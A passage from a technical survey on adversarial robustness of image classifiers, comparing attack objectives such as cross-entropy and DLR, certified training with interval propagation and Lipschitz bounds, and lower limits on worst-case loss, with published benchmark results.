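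An attack can also use the objectives in turn. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, presented at the ESANN conference in April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity used cross-entropy in APGD's short initial phase and the difference of logits ratio (DLR) for the main search. DLR is the largest rival logit minus the true class's logit, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change it.

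They compared these attacks with a targeted version of APGD, which tries several rival classes as targets, one at a time. The table shows the robust accuracy of four WideResNet-28-10 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | DLR | Cross-entropy, then DLR | DLR, then cross-entropy | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 69.55% | 67.29% |
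| CIFAR-100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 39.00% | 43.01% | 38.81% |
| SVHN | 68.27% | 66.21% | 65.11% | 67.51% | 64.02% |
| TinyImageNet | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 36.45% | 31.28% |

The reverse order, starting with DLR and finishing with cross-entropy, was much weaker. The targeted attack was the strongest, as we might expect from the proof by Robey and colleagues, but it took five to seven times as long as the others. On CIFAR-10, it took 1,938 seconds, compared with 276 for the hybrid. Another version of the hybrid, which first moves away from an unlikely class for a few steps, reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 67.44% in about the same time.

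The choice of objective matters less in some settings. For a CIFAR-10 network of the same design with an ℓ2 radius of about 0.5, accuracy was between 83.63% and 84.45% under all five attacks.

### Comparing attacks with proven limits

The worst-case loss increase lies between the increase that an attack finds and the proven limit, so the distance between those two numbers is the sum of two errors:

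proven limit − observed increase = (proven limit − worst case) + (worst case − observed increase)

The first error comes from a loose proof and the second from a weak search. If we don't know the worst case, we can't tell how much each contributes.

In the three-class example, suppose the clean logit differences are (−1, −1), which gives a clean loss of 0.551. The attacker has two options, which raise the loss by 0.482 and 0.196. The largest possible logit differences are 0.1 and −0.1, and substituting both into the loss gives an upper bound of 0.551 on the increase. This bound is 0.069 above the true maximum of 0.482. A search for the smallest margin picks the second option, which makes the bound look 0.354 too high. The extra 0.285 arises because that option raises the loss less than the first.

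To test how tight a loss bound is, we should therefore search for a high loss, even though searching for a small margin is a better way to find errors. We can also run both searches and keep the higher loss.

The same problem affects comparisons with certified accuracy. If someone proved a certified accuracy of 35% for the neural-level-sets network, its accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy would be 44 percentage points higher. AutoAttack's result shows that at least 39 of those points come from PGD's weak search rather than from a loose proof. The other five could come from either.

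AutoAttack may also overestimate robust accuracy. Xie and colleagues combined 17 attacks on the ten CIFAR-10 networks and counted an image as robust only if every attack failed. Accuracy fell 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points below AutoAttack's result on nine of the networks, and from 68.06% to 67.07% on the other. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones, which can make a defence look too robust.

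A proof can also have this weakness if it covers only the perturbations that a particular attack finds. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) notes that some bounds on the error on new data are limited in this way. Because a stronger attack may find worse perturbations, the paper instead bounds a loss that requires the network to classify every point in the ball correctly.

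## What happens when networks are trained on such bounds?

Training on a bound can produce a provably robust network, but only if the bound covers every allowed perturbation. Interval propagation, linear relaxation and Lipschitz constants all give such bounds. With one of these bounds, a worst-logit loss below log 2 proves that no allowed perturbation makes the network misclassify the image.

Other training methods bound the loss only at one perturbed image found by an attack, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee a low loss at other perturbations. If the bound is 0.6, for example, the network classifies that image correctly, but the loss could still be 3 elsewhere in the ball. These methods may still make a network more robust, and researchers can measure the improvement with stronger attacks.

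Even a bound that covers the whole ball holds only for the training images. To certify a test image, we have to compute a new bound for it after training. We can use a slower method that gives a tighter bound, and the result is valid however we trained the network. The training loss therefore doesn't have to be a true upper bound, and in many recent methods it isn't.

### Penalising changes in logit differences

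Tsai and colleagues tested the loss that they had derived for perturbed weights, in which η limits a rival logit's gain on the true class's. For training, they multiplied η by a coefficient λ and added a penalty on the weights:

training loss = clean loss + λ · (largest η) + μ · Σ (largest row sum + largest column sum)

The last sum runs over the layers, and each row or column sum adds up the absolute values of the weights. Tsai and colleagues penalise these sums because large ones weaken their guarantee about performance on new data.

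They trained their small four-layer classifier of handwritten digits to withstand changes of up to 0.01 in every weight. They then attacked the weights with 200 steps of PGD at a range of attack sizes and computed the area under the curve of accuracy against attack size. The best setting, λ = 0.0125 and μ = 0.045, about doubled this area compared with ordinary training. Either penalty alone helped, but less than the best combination. Training on weights that an attack had already perturbed was not effective.

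This training loss is not an upper bound on the perturbed loss. The maximum bound guarantees an upper bound only if λ is at least 1, and here λ is 0.0125. A rough estimate shows why a coefficient of 1 would be impractical. The pixel values of a typical digit add up to about 100, so changing every first-layer weight by 0.01 can move a hidden unit by about 1. If the weights have an average size of 0.05, as in the earlier estimate for this network, the later layers multiply that change by 6.4, 3.2 and 1.6, so the first layer alone contributes about 33 to η. With λ = 1, this would be far larger than the clean loss and training would mostly shrink the weights, while with λ = 0.0125 it adds about 0.4 to the training loss.

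In practice, η served as a penalty on sensitivity, and the area that doubled measures accuracy under one attack. The experiment was small, its settings were chosen from several combinations, and Tsai and colleagues didn't report how much the results varied between random seeds.

Tsai and colleagues' other paper, on attackers who change the input and the weights together, has one term for each type of perturbation. They again used handwritten digits and a four-layer network, and ran 100 steps of PGD on the input and the weights at once. The area under the accuracy curve was about 24% larger for their best network than for one from ordinary adversarial training.

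The best network, however, was trained on adversarial examples in the usual way, with only the weight term added, at a coefficient of 0.005 or less. It didn't use the bound on input perturbations. A network trained with both terms but without adversarial examples had a smaller area. Adversarial training alone had made the network less robust to weight changes than an ordinary network, so there was much for a weight term to improve. Tsai and colleagues also tuned each network separately, so we can't attribute the whole 24% to the new loss. The input radius in training was 0.09 for plain adversarial training, 0.08 or 0.03 with the weight term added, and 0.3 for the network with both terms.

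### Training on the quadratic bound

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* takes existing forms of adversarial training and replaces the cross-entropy on the perturbed image with the quadratic bound. The attack that finds the perturbed image stays the same, so the bound applies only to the loss on that image.

Training on these bounds is mainly meant to improve fast adversarial training, which saves time by using a single-step attack such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Fast adversarial training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the single-step attack but fails badly against projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack.

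The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The first row uses ten steps of PGD in training and the others use single-step attacks. Each pair of numbers gives the accuracy with the usual loss and then with the quadratic loss.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.53% → 80.24% | 48.33% → 49.91% |
| FGSM-PGI | 81.48% → 80.45% | 48.41% → 48.35% |
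| FGSM-UAP | 81.62% → 79.70% | 47.75% → 47.76% |
| FGSM-GA | 82.93% → 79.75% | 45.75% → 47.33% |
| N-FGSM | 81.21% → 80.76% | 45.17% → 47.00% |
| ELLE-A | 82.14% → 77.60% | 43.52% → 45.51% |
| FGSM-RS | 84.32% → 71.13% | 43.34% → 38.48% |
| Free-AT | 75.99% → 72.98% | 41.38% → 42.82% |
| FGSM-CKPT | 90.02% → 87.63% | 37.22% → 41.53% |

Clean accuracy fell in every row. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 1.4 to 4.3 percentage points in six rows, barely changed in two, and fell by almost five points for FGSM-RS. The paper reports that robustness improved for every method except FGSM-RS. This is true under PGD, but under AutoAttack FGSM-PGI also fell, by 0.06 points.

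TRADES without the quadratic loss had higher accuracy under AutoAttack, 50.16%, than any network in the table. Its clean accuracy was 82.11%. It took 3.50 hours to train, compared with 2.64 hours for PGD with the quadratic loss and 0.70 hours for N-FGSM with it. The quadratic loss is therefore more attractive when training time is limited.

Once the network has processed the perturbed image, we know the exact loss there, so it isn't obvious why training on an upper bound should help. If the quadratic bound does help, it must do so by changing the direction or strength of training.

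We can see the change in the three-class example, where the logits move from (4, 1, 0) to (2.5, 2, 0.2). The exact loss on the perturbed input is 0.535, and its gradient with respect to the perturbed logits is (−0.414, 0.355, 0.059). The quadratic loss is 1.034, with gradient (−0.814, 0.547, 0.117). Gradient descent on either loss raises the true class's logit, but the quadratic loss's gradient for that logit is nearly twice as large.

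The quadratic loss also penalises harmless logit changes. If a perturbation raises all ten logits of a CIFAR-10 network by 1, the cross-entropy stays the same, but the quadratic term adds 2.5. For fixed clean logits, the quadratic loss is lowest when the logit change δ equals 2(e_y − p). This target is almost zero on an image that the network classifies correctly with near certainty, so training pulls the perturbed logits towards the clean ones. TRADES similarly pulls the perturbed probabilities towards the clean ones.

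The paper attributes the higher accuracy to a flatter loss around each image when training with the quadratic loss. In its measurements, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the input, averaged over 1,000 test images, was generally smaller with the quadratic loss. This fits the extra penalty on logit changes, but it doesn't show that the flattening caused the higher accuracy.

The paper argues that FGSM-RS explores the ball poorly and often produces misleading adversarial examples, so the quadratic loss smooths the network in unhelpful places. That may be part of the explanation, but FGSM-CKPT had even lower AutoAttack accuracy with the usual loss and gained the most from the quadratic one. The 13-point drop in clean accuracy with FGSM-RS suggests that catastrophic overfitting may have begun early with the quadratic loss. Because the experiments kept the network from the epoch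 with the best accuracy under PGD, they would then have kept one that had barely finished learning.

A second version of the method starts with the quadratic loss and gradually replaces it with the usual loss. With PGD training, this gave 82.78% clean accuracy and 49.02% under AutoAttack, both higher than with the usual loss alone. FGSM-RS training still did poorly, reaching only 39.31% under AutoAttack.

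### Training on bounds that cover the whole ball

In 2018, Wong and Kolter trained several networks directly on the worst-logit loss, using limits from linear relaxation. One was the digit classifier described earlier. The table gives error rates.

| Data | ℓ∞ radius | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, trained on bound | PGD error, trained on bound | Proven limit, trained on bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
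| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activity from phone sensors | 0.05 | 4.95% | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.01 | 16.01% | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

For ordinarily trained networks, the proven limit on error was 100% on all three sets of images. Training on the bound therefore changed the networks in a way that made proofs possible. Wong and Kolter cite only one other proven limit for handwritten digits, 35%, from research done at about the same time.

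Training on these bounds raised the error on clean inputs, which more than doubled for clothing. Training the digit classifier took about five hours on one graphics card, between a hundred and a thousand times as much computation as ordinary training.

Melis and colleagues report that networks trained with linear relaxations consistently do worse than networks trained with interval propagation, even though linear relaxations give tighter bounds. They cite Jovanović and colleagues, who attribute this to the tighter bounds being less continuous and harder to optimise as functions of the weights. Training can also change a network so that interval propagation becomes fairly tight for it, so its looseness on an ordinary network is a poor guide to its value as a training loss.

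Interval propagation used alone regularises the network heavily, which lowers clean accuracy. Recent methods therefore combine it with adversarial training. Melis and colleagues use

training loss = (1 − α) · (distillation on adversarial examples) + α · (worst-logit loss from interval propagation)

The distillation term is the one described earlier, with a robust teacher and a finite target margin. The weight α on the proven bound can be very small. The values tried on TinyImageNet ranged from 0.0005 to 0.05. With so little weight on the bound, the total loss is no longer an upper limit on the worst-case loss.

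A separate verifier produces the proofs after training. It starts with linear bounds. Where those fail, it splits the problem into cases, such as a ReLU unit being on or off, and bounds each case separately. This is too slow to repeat throughout training but feasible for a test set.

The next table compares this method with published results for interval propagation alone. All the radii are in the ℓ∞ norm.

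| Data and radius | Interval propagation: clean | Interval propagation: certified | With distillation: clean | With distillation: AutoAttack | With distillation: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.87% | 98.26% | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54% | 93.80% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
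| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77% | 19.82% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

On MNIST with radius 0.1, a certified accuracy of 98.53% means the error is provably at most 1.47%, about a quarter of the 2018 figure. Clean error is also lower, at 0.75%.

Training on a loss that is not a strict upper bound raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nine points at a radius of 2/255, but by only about half a point at 8/255. This may be because most of the interval-propagation bound is slack at a small radius, so a strict bound trains the network to guard against outputs that no perturbation can produce.

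At 8/255, the network's strict robust accuracy must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%. A better verifier or a stronger attack could therefore change the measured result by less than one percentage point, and much higher robust accuracy would require a different network.

The teacher in that experiment had an accuracy of 73.55% on clean images and 41.99% under AutoAttack. The student gained certificates but was almost 20 points less accurate than the teacher on clean images and about 5 points less accurate under attack. Melis and colleagues put the teacher's certified accuracy at roughly zero, but this estimate is based on ten images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds.

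α controls this trade-off. Lowering it on TinyImageNet raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy rose at first, because the network classified more images correctly, but then fell sharply as the proofs began to fail.

Differences between the best methods are small. De Palma's method, which trains the student to match the teacher's internal features, has published results of 64.60% certified and 81.55% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Its certified accuracy is half a point lower than that of the method of Melis and colleagues, and its clean accuracy is over two points higher. When Melis and colleagues retrained De Palma's method with their own teacher and settings, its certified accuracy was only 59.80%, so the ranking is sensitive to the teacher and settings used.

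Another design, SortNet, replaces the usual ReLU layers with layers whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. It did better at the larger radius, with 40.39% certified and 54.84% clean accuracy at 8/255. It did not do better at smaller radii, where its certified accuracy was 56.94% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 18.18% on TinyImageNet.

### Training for a large distance to the boundary

A known Lipschitz constant makes the worst-logit loss especially simple. In the ℓ2 norm, every rival has the same limit, A_k = √2 · L · ε, so we can subtract this amount once from the true class's logit and compute the ordinary cross-entropy:

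worst-case loss ≤ log(1 + exp(√2 · L · ε) · Σ_{k≠y} exp(d_k))

For the two-layer network with ε = 0.1, this gives a bound of 0.027, compared with a clean loss of 0.018. The bound holds for every perturbation in the ball, and once we know L, training on it takes little more computation than ordinary training.

Brau and colleagues trace this loss to Tsuzuku and colleagues. A later version divides the logits by a temperature t and multiplies the resulting loss by t. Raising t never lowers the scaled loss, so it remains an upper bound when t is at least 1. Higher temperatures help at large radii but reduce clean accuracy.

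Other Lipschitz methods train for certification directly. The hinge loss max(0, √2 · L · ε − m) is zero once the margin m is large enough to certify the chosen radius ε, so it doesn't reward larger margins. GloRo adds an artificial class whose logit is √2 · L · ε above the second-highest of the K original logits. An image is certified when this extra class doesn't have the highest logit, so ordinary cross-entropy over the K + 1 classes trains the network to make certifiable predictions.

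These losses all require someone to choose ε beforehand. A different approach tries to move the decision boundary as far as possible from each image. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, argue that increasing the logit margin doesn't necessarily do this, because the logits may change rapidly near the boundary. They therefore use a lower limit on the distance itself:

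distance ≥ min over k ≠ y of (z_y − z_k) / L_k

Here L_k is a Lipschitz constant for the difference between those two logits. Like the certified radius, this limit on the distance stays the same if we rescale the logits.

The training loss is the clean cross-entropy plus a penalty that decreases as the limit grows. The penalty applies only to images the network already classifies correctly. To let every rival class influence training, Fazlyab and colleagues replace the minimum with a smooth function based on log-sum-exp. This function is never above the minimum, so the limit remains valid, and it is below the minimum by at most log(K − 1)/t, where t controls the smoothness.

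Much of the benefit comes from bounding each logit difference directly. For the MNIST network, the average L_k was 64.1, while √2 times the whole network's constant was 419.8, so the same margin certifies a radius about 6.5 times larger. Both figures come from a new method for combining the layers. Multiplying the layers' norms instead gives 2,760 rather than 419.8, and certifies barely 1% of the test images at a radius of 1.58.

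The table compares their networks with GloRo's. All the radii are in the ℓ2 norm.

| Data and radius | Training method | Clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | GloRo | 92.9% | 68.9% | 50.1% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | Distance penalty | 96.27% | 88.04% | 63.37% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | GloRo | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Distance penalty | 74.82% | 72.31% | 64.16% |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | GloRo | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |
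| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | Distance penalty | 23.97% | 23.04% | 17.98% |

The distance penalty clearly helped on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, training with it gave certified accuracy slightly above the 63.8% of a much larger network built from layers with Lipschitz constants of at most 1. Fazlyab and colleagues describe their TinyImageNet result as on par with the state of the art, but their comparison includes a method with 23.4% certified accuracy, over five points higher than theirs.

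The certified accuracy of 64.16% on CIFAR-10 is close to the 65.08% from distillation, but the two results allow very different perturbations. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 limits the Euclidean length of the change to 0.14. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 allows a Euclidean length of up to 0.43 but limits the change to each input value much more tightly.

MMA training, which Ding, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2018, is also meant to increase the distance to the boundary, but it measures that distance with an attack. For each correctly classified image, it searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction and trains the network on the loss at that point. Each image gets its own radius, which can grow during training. The attack may miss a closer point on the boundary, so the measured distance can be too large and isn't a certificate.

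More training data helps both kinds of method. Brau and colleagues report that adding artificially generated images has raised the certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks by up to 8%. One study they cite found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5%. The best accuracy under attack they report on CIFAR-10 is 74%, from adversarial training with 300 million generated images. That network has no certificates. The trend fitted in the same work predicts a plateau near 90%, which would take about a billion times as much computation to reach.

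### A lower limit for every classifier

Some adversarial loss is unavoidable if the allowed perturbations are large enough. Suppose two images belong to different classes and their balls overlap. An attacker can then turn both images into the same input. Whatever network we use, it must give that input a single list of probabilities. If the first image's class gets probability q, the second's gets at most 1 − q, and the average loss on the two images is at least

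½[−log q − log(1 − q)] ≥ log 2

The minimum occurs at q = ½. If we can divide a share s of a data set into separate pairs of this kind, every classifier has an average worst-case loss of at least s · log 2. When half the images are in such pairs, this bound is about 0.347.

An image may overlap with several others, which changes the best probabilities. Suppose a cat image overlaps with two dog images. Giving "cat" a probability of ½ at both shared points makes the average loss 0.693. Giving it ⅓ raises the loss on the cat to 1.099 but lowers it to 0.405 on each dog, for an average of 0.637, which is the lowest possible. In general, we choose a guaranteed probability q_i for each image to minimise the average of −log q_i, subject to q_i + q_j ≤ 1 for every overlapping pair from different classes. The minimum is a lower limit on the average worst-case loss.

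Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues developed limits of this kind in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021), with an efficient algorithm for computing them on real data. They found that existing robust training methods left the loss well above the limit at larger perturbation radii.

Overlap is not the obstacle at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. Two ℓ∞ balls of that radius overlap only if the original images differ by at most 16/255 in all 3,072 input values, and two unrelated photographs almost always differ by more than that in at least one value. The limit for such a data set is therefore close to zero, and a classifier that had memorised every image and its ball could reach it. It might still fail on new images, which the limit for a fixed data set doesn't cover.
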